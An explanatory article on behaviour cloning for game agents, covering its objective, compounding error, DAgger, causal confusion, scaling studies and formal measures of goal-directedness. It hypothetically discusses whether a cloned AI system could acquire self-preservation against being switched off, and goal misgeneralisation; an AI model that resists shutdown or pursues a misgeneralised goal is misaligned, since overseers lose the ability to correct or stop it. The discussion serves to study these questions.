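# Goal-directed behaviour and generalisation in agents trained by behaviour cloning

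## What is behaviour cloning, and what does the question ask?

Behaviour cloning trains a neural network to act by having it predict what somebody else did. For example, software can record someone playing Minecraft, a video game in which players roam a world of blocks, gather materials and build things. The recording includes the screen and every key press and mouse movement. A network learns to predict from the recorded frames which keys the player pressed next at each moment. The researchers then connect the network to a live game, where its predictions control the keyboard. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale at OpenAI in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. OpenAI reports that the resulting agent chops down trees, turns the logs into planks, swims and hunts animals for food.

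The question is whether such an agent wants the wood or only reproduces what players do. It was never rewarded for collecting wood, but someone who watched it walk up to a tree and hit the trunk until a log dropped would naturally say that it was after the log. A more cautious observer would say that players in front of trees tend to hit them, and that the network does the same. Both descriptions fit what happens at that tree, so watching the agent at more trees will not decide between them. They lead to different predictions once something changes, for instance if hitting trees stops yielding wood. In 2022, participants in an online forum argued over such a Minecraft imitator, and over whether it would ever try to stop people from switching it off.

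The method is much older than these game agents. *Cortex* (2026), which presents a cloned agent for the shooter Quake, names ALVINN, a network that learnt to steer a vehicle, as an early example. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, cite 1988 work on autonomous driving as a classical application. Part of the method's appeal is that for many tasks, such as gripping an object with a robot hand, it is easy to demonstrate the behaviour but hard to write a formula that scores it.

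### Demonstrations, policies and action spaces

A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of observations and the actions that the demonstrator took in response. The demonstrator may be a person or a program. In *LM-GRASP* (2026), it is a search procedure that orders jobs, and the network learns to place the next job as the search would have. The demonstrator does not have to be good at the task. Foster and colleagues call theirs an "expert" but stress that they do not assume it is optimal.

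Most gameplay video on the internet is an incomplete demonstration, because it shows the screen but not the player's inputs. *Pixels to Keys* (2026) notes that few online videos come with keyboard and mouse labels. Baker and colleagues used a second network to estimate the missing key presses from the frames before and after each one. *NitroGen* (2026), which describes a cloned agent for hundreds of games, extracts actions from videos in which the player's software displays the inputs on screen. So in some of the largest datasets, the demonstrator's actions are estimates.

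The demonstrators' goals also vary. In *PLAICraft*, He, Weilbach and colleagues (2025) released 5,525 hours of Minecraft play by 232 people. They gave the players no tasks, and Minecraft itself sets no explicit goal. Some players built bases together and a few robbed their neighbours. If a network did learn a goal from recordings like these, it could be any one of many.

A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the policy is a network that takes in frames and outputs probabilities for the keys, and the program draws an action from them. Systems differ in what "the situation" includes. Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki (2020), in *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games*, gave their networks only the current screen image, so anything resembling persistence had to come from what was on the screen at that moment. The policy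 of Baker and colleagues also receives earlier frames, which could allow it to continue something it began.

The *action space* is the set of outputs the agent can produce. In one test by Kanervisto and colleagues, on the shooter Doom, it consisted of three buttons: turn left, turn right and move forward. In another study, He and colleagues recorded 79 keys and buttons, plus mouse movement, a hundred times a second.

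### The training objective

Training adjusts the network's weights, written $\theta$, so as to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the frame at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action that the demonstrator took there, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$ is the probability that the network gives to that action after the frames so far. (Baker and colleagues put a minus sign in front and minimise, which comes to the same thing.)

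Suppose a demonstration has two steps. The player faces a tree and presses the attack key, then faces a half-broken trunk and presses it again. Early in training, the network gives the first press a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.5. The sum of their natural logarithms is −0.223 − 0.693 = −0.916, which is the logarithm of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, the probability that the network assigns to the two presses together. After more training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, and the sum has risen to −0.105 − 0.357 = −0.462. The sum would reach its maximum of zero if the network gave each press a probability of 1.

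Putting all the probability on one action gives the best score only if players always do the same thing. Suppose ten recordings contain the same view, and seven players attack while three walk away. If the network attacks with probability $p$, the sum of the log probabilities is $7 \log p + 3 \log(1-p)$. This peaks at about −6.11 when $p = 0.7$, whereas a network that attacks with probability 0.9 gets −7.65. The best-scoring network therefore chooses each action as often as the players did, including their mistakes, even when one action is plainly better. Kanervisto and colleagues found that their agents did better when they drew actions from these probabilities than when they always took the most likely one.

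What happened in the game, such as whether the log dropped or a zombie killed the character, affects the score only by changing what the player did next. The sum covers only situations in the recordings, so two networks that give the same probabilities in all of those situations get the same score, even if they would behave very differently elsewhere. One might in effect be a large table of responses, while the other infers the player's goal and predicts actions from it.

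Baker and colleagues lean towards the second picture, at least as a description of the task. They write that the cloned model "must learn to infer intent" from past frames alone, and give this as a reason why cloning needs so much data. This is plausible, since a player who has just gathered wood will probably open the crafting menu soon, and a network that detects the plan will predict the next clicks better. But a network could estimate a player's aim without having that aim itself, and much of the dispute is about whether it comes to have the aim when it plays the game.

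Reinforcement learning, by contrast, rewards an agent for the outcomes of its actions and makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. In the tree example, the reward would depend on whether a log dropped, regardless of whether any human had ever chopped wood that way. The agent can therefore discover behaviour that nobody showed it, provided it first succeeds by chance. This is very unlikely in Minecraft, where collecting one log takes 60 attack inputs in a row. Baker and colleagues calculate that an agent choosing at random between attacking and not attacking would manage it with a probability of $(1/2)^{60}$, or roughly one in a billion billion. A cloned agent doesn't need to search this way, but it gets no feedback from reward. It is therefore natural to guess that an agent trained for reward pursues a goal. That guess is much less obvious for a cloned agent, whose goals, if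 it has any, would have to come from the demonstrations or from how the network generalises from them.

Developers train language models with the same objective. If the observation is the text so far and the action is the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word), the sum above is the standard objective of next-word prediction. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) treats next-word prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. The demonstrators are the people who wrote the training text. According to *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), imitation is the main method in both the first, broad training of a language model and its supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of texts. Developers also use reinforcement learning to align the model with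 human preferences.

Language models that have not yet undergone reinforcement learning are thus a second source of evidence about imitation. This evidence applies only partly to game agents, because written text includes people's stated reasons, their fear of death and many stories about machines that resist shutdown, while a log of key presses includes none of these.

### Three meanings of "beyond the training actions"

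Asking whether a cloned agent can go beyond its training actions can mean different things. In the mildest sense, it means using a familiar action in a new situation. Minecraft generates its terrain procedurally, so a cloned agent in a new world rarely sees the exact view from a recording, and it has to press the attack key in front of trees that no demonstrator saw.

A new combination or sequence of familiar actions requires more of the agent. For example, one player in the recordings swims across a river and another climbs a hill. The agent does both on one trip because the hill lies behind the river.

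Other actions never occur in the recordings, such as pressing a key that no player pressed. Behaviour cloning makes these actions less likely, because the objective lowers the probability of pressing a key every time the demonstrator does not press it. If the key is missing from the action space, the agent cannot press it at all. For example, the Doom agent with three movement buttons can never fire a gun.

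With a keyboard and mouse, almost all new behaviour consists of new sequences of familiar inputs. *Game-TARS* (2025) is designed around this and uses the same mouse movements, mouse clicks and key presses for every game, whereas earlier agents typically had a separate list of actions for each game. On such a list, "craft a table" might be a single action, and it would be wholly new to an agent that had never seen it used. Baker and colleagues estimate that a proficient Minecraft player needs about 970 consecutive inputs to craft a table, and these use the same keys as everything else in the game. The combination of buttons pressed at a single moment can also be new. The networks of Kanervisto and colleagues have a separate output for each button and treat the buttons as independent. With 20 on/off buttons, the number in the Minecraft recordings that Baker and colleagues commissioned, such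 a network can produce about a million combinations, most of which players will never have used.

Any few minutes of play form a sequence of inputs that no recording contains exactly, so novelty alone shows little. The interesting cases are those in which the new sequence achieves something that no demonstrator achieved. The objection that a cloned agent "can only output actions from its training data" is true of most keyboard agents, but it rules out little, because the agent can combine familiar key presses in new ways, just as a person at a typewriter can write new text with a fixed set of keys.

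### The survival of the character and of the system

"Self-preservation" is ambiguous too, because it could refer to the game character or to the AI system that controls it. The character can die, and the system can end when someone stops the program, deletes the network's weights or retrains them into something else. Neither event implies the other. In Minecraft, as He and colleagues observe, "the agent persists through its avatar's deaths". The character reappears and play goes on, though it loses its belongings unless someone picks them up soon enough. He and colleagues add that dying may even be part of a strategy.

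Gameplay recordings contain many examples of people keeping characters alive. In the three-button Doom test, the character constantly loses health and has to find medical kits in a small maze, and the score is the time it survives. A network that copies such play well will steer towards medical kits. This is self-preservation of the character in a behavioural sense, but it is no evidence of a tendency to protect the network. The Doom screen doesn't show the computer on which the network runs, and the three buttons can't affect it. Recordings also tend to stop at the point that would be relevant, the end of a session. The software of He and colleagues closes the session as soon as the player disconnects or leaves the game window, so the data don't include anything the player does about the session ending.

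### The three questions

The question has three parts. Do cloned agents behave as if they pursued goals? How far do they generalise beyond the situations, combinations and actions in the recordings they were trained on? Could imitation alone give the system itself, and not just the character, a drive such as self-preservation?

Goals and generalisation are hard to separate. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two players of noughts and crosses. One uses minimax, which finds the best move by looking ahead through the possible replies, and the other reads its moves from a stored table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player still plays optimally, but the table player loses to almost anybody. On this view, saying that an agent pursues a goal is a prediction about what it will do in new circumstances, where the cloning objective does not determine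 the network's behaviour. Self-preservation as a means to something else depends on both goals and generalisation, because the agent needs a goal and has to act on it in a situation that no demonstration covered. An agent may instead protect itself just by copying demonstrators who protected themselves, which would require much less of it.

There is less evidence on all three than you might expect from the number of impressive agents, because few well-known agents are trained by cloning alone. The Minecraft agent of Baker and colleagues is most famous for making a diamond pickaxe, but it did so only after reinforcement learning was added to cloning, so that result can't show what cloning achieves by itself. SIMA 2 is the successor to a Google DeepMind agent that follows instructions in 3D games, and *GTAGym* (2026) describes it as adding higher-level reasoning and self-improvement. The *Game-TARS*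 agent has actions for "thinking" as well as key presses.

Reward can also influence a cloned agent through the demonstrator. *NitroGen* notes that earlier cloned agents relied on human demonstrations or on data generated by reinforcement learning, and Foster and colleagues cloned experts that had learnt from reward in their game and simulated-walking experiments. A clone of such an expert receives no reward itself but copies behaviour that reward has shaped, so a goal it seems to pursue may be left over from the expert's training. The *NitroGen* agent comes closer to a clean case of behaviour cloning because it uses no language instructions and learns only to map frames of gameplay videos to the accompanying inputs.

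## What happens when a cloned agent leaves the situations it was shown?

Training scores a cloned agent only in situations its demonstrators reached, but during live play the agent's own key presses determine what it sees next. Suppose the recorded players always cross a narrow bridge along the middle. The agent copies them almost perfectly, but at one step it turns slightly too far and drifts towards the edge. No recording shows the view from there, so the network's prediction may be little better than a guess. A second mistake is now more likely, and it takes the agent to a view even less like the recordings. After a few such steps the agent falls off, a failure known as *compounding error*. This doesn't happen when a network labels photographs, because a wrong label doesn't affect which photograph comes next.

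### How quickly the cost grows

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, for example 1 for every step spent off the bridge. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average probability that the clone chooses a different action from the demonstrator, measured in the situations that the demonstrator reaches. Then

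$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\hat\pi$ is the clone's policy and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's.

Suppose that $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, which is five seconds of play at 20 actions a second. Suppose also that the agent never recovers, so every step from its first mistake onwards has a cost of 1. The probability that it has made a mistake by step $t$ is $1 - 0.999^t$, and adding this up over the 100 steps gives an expected cost of about 5. The bound allows up to 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected cost would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises the expected cost without recovery to about 19, nearly four times as much, because a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps after it.

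The extra error grows with the square of the task's length only in the worst case, though this does happen in some problems. Most mistakes in a game like Minecraft do little harm. Human players also often turn too far and turn back, so their recordings contain many small recoveries that a network can learn from, which a flawless demonstrator's recordings would lack.

### Demonstrations from the clone's own mistakes

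If a clone fails because nobody demonstrated what to do at the edge of the bridge, one remedy is to let it go there and ask the demonstrator. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning. The clone then plays, and the demonstrator states which action they would have taken in each situation it reached. These answers are added to the original recordings, a new policy is trained on the combined data, and the cycle repeats. The agent still gets no reward, but the demonstrator has to be available throughout training, so the method can't be used with old videos alone.

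After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with $T$. The number $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can always get back to the middle of the bridge at a cost of three steps, $u$ is 3, and the growth is linear in $T$. With an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps, the main term is 0.3. If one wrong step drops the character into a ravine from which nobody can climb out, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the square is back. The error $\varepsilon_N$ also differs from the earlier $\varepsilon$. It is the error of the best available policy on the situations that the successive clones reached, so the guarantee is only useful if some policy can imitate the demonstrator there as well. The proof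 further requires a strongly convex loss (roughly, a bowl-shaped one), which training a deep network doesn't provide.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space and that the kart can fall off. A person supplied the correct steering, and the policy was a linear function of the colours on the screen. With plain cloning, extra laps of demonstration did not reduce falls, because the laps were very similar and showed almost no recoveries from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

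### When plain cloning avoids the square

Foster and colleagues later showed that plain cloning has a better guarantee than this history suggests, provided it uses the logarithmic loss, the standard objective of making the recorded actions as probable as possible. Their analysis looks at whole runs instead of single steps. A run is faulty if the clone departs from the demonstrator anywhere in it, and $\rho$ is the probability of a faulty run.

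Up to the first departure, the clone has seen exactly what the demonstrator would have seen. For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, it therefore makes no difference to $\rho$ whether the clone is playing live or predicting along the demonstrator's runs. Its performance on the demonstrations carries over to live play. After a departure, the worst that can happen is that the run earns nothing, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$, where $R$ is the largest total reward that a run can earn. (The reward here only grades the finished agent and plays no part in training.)

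In the bridge example, $\rho$ is about 10% for 100 steps and 18% for 200, because the error per step stays fixed at 0.001. The new result is that training with the logarithmic loss can keep $\rho$ below a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the run at all. With $n$ demonstrations and a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $J$ now stands for expected total reward:

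$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there are a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations. With 95% confidence, the clone's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the demonstrator's, whether the task takes a hundred steps or a hundred thousand. A real network can represent far more than a million policies, so the example illustrates only the form of the guarantee. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows with the length of the task, and so does the clone's possible shortfall in reward, but only linearly.

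All this depends on three assumptions. The set of candidate policies must contain the demonstrator's own. The agent must use the same weights at every step, as practically every modern agent does, because otherwise the set of candidates grows with $T$. And the demonstrator must be deterministic. If the demonstrator's choices vary and every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, unless the variation makes little difference to the outcome. This matters for game agents because human players vary a great deal.

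Foster and colleagues cloned reward-trained demonstrators on simulated walking and the Atari game BeamRider, and the gap between clone and demonstrator did not widen as the tasks got longer. This is compatible with the result for the kart that kept falling off. A linear function of pixel colours can hardly reproduce a person's steering, so the kart experiment very probably violates the assumption that the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates. Foster and colleagues list such a mismatch among the practical issues that their comparison with methods like DAgger may not cover.

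### Continuous actions

The problem is much worse for actions that can take any value in a range, such as the angle of a steering wheel or the force in a robot's joint. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that the clone's error in live operation can then exceed its error on the demonstrations by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. For example, an error of 0.001 that grows by 10% at every step reaches almost 14 after 100 steps. The result holds even for stable systems, where disturbances quickly die out when left alone. It assumes that the demonstrator and the clone are both smooth and deterministic, and that the clone is trained without knowledge of how its actions affect the system. Adding noise to the clone's actions doesn't help if the noise doesn't depend on the situation.

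The proof uses two systems that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each system has a demonstrator whose corrections keep it stable but would destabilise the other. Any agent that imitates well must therefore destabilise one of them. An agent that did nothing would be safe in both, since both settle by themselves, but it would imitate badly. In a simulation of such a system, a conventional clone accumulated large errors, and random inputs or no inputs eventually worked better than any of the learnt policies.

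One way to avoid this problem is to commit to a short series of actions before looking again, which roboticists call action chunking. Another is to use diffusion policies, which generate actions through a random process that can differ greatly from one situation to the next. In the simulation, diffusion policies did better than the conventional clone, and those that committed to four or eight actions did better still. Plain cloning is also enough if the demonstrations are varied enough in the states they cover, which fits what happened with the near-identical kart laps.

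The 2024 and 2025 results are compatible. The argument of Foster and colleagues relies on a clone that can match the demonstrator exactly for a whole run, which is possible with key presses. But as Simchowitz and colleagues point out, if the demonstrator turns the wheel by 3.127 degrees and the clone turns it by 3.126, the clone has already departed, so $\rho$ is practically 1 and the bound is uninformative. The simulated walker also has continuous actions, but it doesn't refute Simchowitz and colleagues, because they proved only that some problems are hard. Exact matching is mostly possible for game agents, since keys are discrete and developers often sort mouse movements into a limited number of bins. Still, neither theorem describes a network cloned from hundreds of inconsistent human players, so how far such an agent drifts has to be measured.

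### Copying the brake light

A clone may have learnt the wrong rule even if it predicts every demonstration correctly, which is a separate problem from compounding error. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two cloned drivers. One network sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same image with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded braking well, but only the network that can't see the dashboard drives well on the road. The other has learnt to brake when the light is on. Because the light comes on only after the car starts braking, the car doesn't stop when a pedestrian steps out.

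This is *causal confusion*: the network predicts actions from something that accompanies them in the recordings but doesn't cause them. Extra information made the driver worse, which is unexpected in ordinary supervised learning. Testing the network on unseen recordings doesn't expose the problem, because the light and the braking go together in those too, and the link breaks only when the clone is in control.

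In practice, the misleading clue is often the agent's own previous action. Suppose a player changes keys once a second and the software records 20 frames a second. A network that repeats the last action is then right 19 times out of 20 without using the screen image. In live play it has only its own actions to repeat, so if it starts by standing still, it may go on standing still. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, and *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) attributes it to the high correlation between successive actions. Kanervisto and colleagues' networks received only the current screen image, so they had no earlier key presses to copy.

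de Haan and colleagues tested the effect by printing a symbol for the previous action on the screen of Atari games. In Pong, the networks that saw the symbol predicted unseen demonstrations better than networks trained on the original screen, yet they scored fewer points when they played. The authors also point to an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the driving world of Grand Theft Auto V, whose training was cloning with DAgger-like disturbances. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrator better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). On the road it covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and had about twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. Histories contain useful information as well, of course, so removing them is a crude cure.

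De Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can act on any subset of its input features, then finding out which subset is right. This can be done by asking the demonstrator a few well-chosen questions or by comparing the rewards from trial runs, though the second method brings reward into the training. *GABRIL* (2025) still describes causal confusion as common, and uses recordings of where people looked to direct the network towards the relevant parts of the image.

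### Whether more data and larger networks help

A simpler remedy might be to use larger networks and more data. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, using more than 8,300 hours of recordings by experienced players of over 40 games, including Doom, Quake, Minecraft and many Roblox games. They trained networks with 150 million, 300 million, 600 million and 1.2 billion parameters to predict key presses and mouse movements. The scaling tests used between 6% and 100% of a set of about 500 million frames. Training used no reward and was almost pure behaviour cloning, with less than 1% of the data coming from a DAgger-like procedure in which a person took over when the agent got stuck.

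They began with a toy version of the brake light. The network sees whether there is an obstacle, whether the brake was on at the previous step, and three features of random noise. The right policy is to brake for obstacles only. Obstacles last for several steps, so the brake light is on during most of the braking. The score is

$$c = \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, light off}) - \log p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light on})$$

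A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first situation and 0.1 in the second scores about 2.2, and one that decides whether to brake based on the light scores below zero. All networks with at least one non-linear layer came close to the right policy, and deeper ones did so faster. A purely linear network made no progress, even though a linear solution exists.

The toy problem also shows why more data can help. The light fails to match the presence of an obstacle only when one has just appeared or disappeared. These moments are rare, but the recordings include them, and a network that relies on the light can't predict them correctly. If the light and the obstacle always coincided, the network couldn't learn to distinguish them from any amount of data.

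In real games nobody can list the true causes of each key press, so Yue and colleagues measured something narrower, namely how strongly the predictions depend on the screen as opposed to the record of earlier actions. They replaced about half of the frames with frames from other scenes of the same game, left the record of actions unchanged, and compared the network's predictions before and after:

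$$\text{score}(f) = \sum_{b}\sum_{c} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(o_{b,c}, a_{b,c}) \,\|\, f(\tilde o_{b,c}, a_{b,c})\big)$$

$o$ stands for the original frames, $\tilde o$ for the altered ones and $a$ for the recorded actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The sum runs over 32 recordings, each checked at ten points. A pure copycat would score zero, because altering the frames wouldn't change its predictions.

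The score rose with network size and the amount of data, but larger networks did not reliably score higher when trained on the smallest data set, of about 30 million frames. The error in predicting unseen play also fell steadily as data increased. For the largest network, the fitted curve implies that doubling the data removes about 15% of the error that more data can remove, so halving that removable error would take about 19 times as much data.

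This is good evidence that scale weakens the copycat habit, but weaker evidence about causal confusion in general. A network that relied on the dashboard brake light could still get a high score, because the light is part of the image and the network would be sensitive to swapped frames. The score also kept rising when networks were already overfitting (memorising their training data at the expense of new data). At some points in training, a 600-million-parameter network trained on only 30 million frames scored higher than one trained on 500 million. The comparison by size holds when each network is taken at the point where it predicted unseen play best.

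Play improved less clearly than prediction. Human judges consistently preferred videos of the larger networks. In a simple shooting game, the largest network scored highest, at 37, while the smallest scored 24. But hovercraft lap times showed no clear trend. In one set of three runs per network, they averaged 42, 37, 44 and 37 seconds from the smallest network to the largest. When Yue and colleagues first trained a 600-million-parameter network on about ten times as much video with estimated key presses, it predicted play much better than its counterpart, but the judges did not significantly prefer it.

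In the same project, an agent could also leave the recorded situations without first making a mistake. Early networks did well on recordings and badly in live games, partly because the training software and the live software shrank the screen image with different functions. The resulting images looked identical to a person, but the network's predictions differed. Making the functions identical, and randomly varying colours, blur and position during training, reduced the gap.

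### Lack of skill and lack of a goal

A cloned agent may stand still, walk into a wall or fall off a track because its demonstrations never showed what to do there, so these failures can misleadingly suggest that it has no goal. Ross and colleagues trained an agent to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a planning program that could simulate the game's future exactly. The agent's policy consisted of four linear classifiers, one for each button. Under this policy, Mario often ended up right against an obstacle and stayed there. The planner always jumped well before an obstacle, so the recordings never showed how to get away from one at close range, and getting stuck was therefore no evidence against a goal. After DAgger added the planner's answers for those positions, the same kind of policy got past the obstacles and covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in an average stage. This improvement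 was not evidence of a goal either, because the planner had supplied the right buttons for those positions.

Agents in Quake failed for a different reason. In one maze, a door opens only after the player presses three red buttons, and the agents trained by Yue and colleagues often left some unpressed. Adding the written instruction "press the red button" raised the success rate substantially at every network size, although each figure comes from only five runs. The agents could evidently press buttons, so lack of skill doesn't explain the omissions. Yue and colleagues attribute them to the training, in which skipping a button counts for little because it is only a slight deviation from what the players did. An agent that wanted the door open would have had good reason to press all three buttons, unless it had never learnt what they do.

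We can learn about an agent's goals from a change of circumstances only if the agent can still act competently afterwards. It may then keep pursuing the same outcome, stop pursuing it, or competently pursue the wrong one, which is known as goal misgeneralisation. A game the agent has never seen changes the images, rules and sensible aims at once, so bad play is especially hard to interpret.

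## How can anyone tell whether a cloned agent pursues a goal?

Researchers use two standards. Under the behavioural standard, an agent pursues an outcome if it reaches that outcome from many different starting points and gets back on course after a disturbance. Under the internal standard, the network must represent the outcome and use that representation to choose its actions. An agent can meet one standard without the other. A large enough table of responses would steer a character to a tree from every position listed in it, even though nothing in the table represents the tree. A network might also use a representation of the tree to choose its actions, but choose them too poorly to get there.

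### The intentional stance

The behavioural standard draws heavily on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In his terms, we take the *intentional stance* when we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) interprets Dennett as holding that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only say how well that description fits.

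*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas physics does. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple descriptions. The third example is a computer that plays Go. Orseau and colleagues point to AlphaGo's policy network, which plays well even without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be a huge list of weights, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot of its behaviour. DeepMind trained such a network to predict human moves, then improved a copy of it by reinforcement learning. A purely reactive network can therefore count as pursuing a goal under the behavioural standard.

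Some writers on AI safety accept this and speak of wanting in a behaviourist sense. They argue that such wanting is nearly the same as being good at long tasks, because long tasks in a complicated world keep going wrong, and only a system that keeps correcting its course towards its target will finish them. If so, a Minecraft clone that reliably completed a day-long building project in unfamiliar worlds would want the building in this sense, however it was trained. The argument doesn't establish what the target is, which could be something that merely correlated with the demonstrators' goal. It is also weaker when the demonstrators met the same obstacles, because the clone can then copy each recovery separately.

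### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. An observer watches a system's actions and compares two explanations. A "device" maps inputs directly to outputs, while an "agent" acts so as to reach some goal. If both explanations start out equally likely,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability that the observed actions would have under the agent explanation, averaged over possible goals, and $M_d$ is the same for the device explanation, averaged over possible devices.

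One experiment compared two explanations for the path of a triangle through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle was not trained, and the experimenters chose its path themselves. Under the device explanation, the triangle could react only to the square in front and to its own last move. Under the agent explanation, it headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the negative logarithm of the probability was 11.31 for the agent explanation and 18.16 for the device explanation, a difference that makes the agent explanation about 940 times as likely. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the values were 37.48 for an agent and 18.01 for a device, which strongly favours a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent because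 the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

On another path, the triangle first approached the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. If agents could change goals on the way, the agent explanation scored 30.30 and the device explanation 64.49, where lower is better. If each agent had to stick to one goal, the agent explanation scored 92.14, and the device explanation would have scored better. So whether the same path is attributed to an agent or a device depends on which goals and changes of goal the observer allows for. This matters for clones of human players, who keep switching between gathering, building and fighting.

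The devices in this test were also weak rivals to the goal explanation. For a cloned agent, the natural rival explanation, "it does what the players did here", is much stronger than a simple reflex. It predicts the same behaviour as "it wants wood" wherever the players wanted wood.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score for how well a given goal predicts an agent's actions. In slightly simplified notation,

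$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi'(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $U$ is the goal, written as a function that scores outcomes, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action taken there, and $|A|$ is the number of available actions. The set $\Pi_U$ contains one kind of pursuer for each possible level of success at $U$. Each is as random as it can be while achieving that level, hence the name "maximum entropy". Because the set includes less successful pursuers, an agent can count as goal-directed without being perfect. The score is how much better the best-fitting pursuer predicts the agent than blind guessing does.

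MacDermott and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a small grid. The cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can tell which side the cheese is on. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse does the same, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Blind guessing gives each direction a probability of one half, which has a logarithm of −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, and one that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two directions. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as hard to explain by chance.

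The score depends on how difficult the goal is. In a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one side, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area and calculated the best policy for each size. The policy's score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, because an agent is more likely to reach a large target by accident. When an algorithm searched for the goal that best explained the same behaviour, the score stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest part of the target. By the same reasoning, a Minecraft clone provides little evidence of a goal by collecting a log in a dense forest, and more by regularly finding diamonds deep underground.

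Someone has to choose the outcomes before computing the score, because any deterministic policy looks perfectly directed at performing the actions it performs. Computing the score also requires running different policies in the environment, so recordings alone aren't enough.

### Why a perfect clone scores as high as the player

A measure of this kind can't tell a clone that has the player's goal from one that only has the player's habits, provided both copy perfectly. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) states the underlying fact. If the demonstrator's policy is among the candidates and training finds the best possible solution, then

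$$\hat\pi(a \mid h) = \pi^*(a \mid h)$$

for almost every history $h$ that occurs in the demonstrations, where $\hat\pi$ is the clone's policy and $\pi^*$ the demonstrator's. The goal-directedness score contains only the probabilities of actions and the situations in which the agent takes them. Both are the same for player and clone, so their scores are equal, and the calculation of Orseau and colleagues has the same limitation.

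The mouse example shows how to solve this problem. Suppose that in every demonstration the cheese is on the right and the demonstrator goes right. One clone learns to follow the cheese and another learns to go right, and both score 0.69. If the cheese is then on the left in half of the trials, the first clone still scores 0.69. The second clone is unchanged and still goes right, so it reaches the cheese only half of the time. A model that assumes it is pursuing cheese now predicts its moves no better than guessing, and its score drops to zero.

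MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the situations where it was measured, and suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds interventions into its definition of an agent, which is roughly something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

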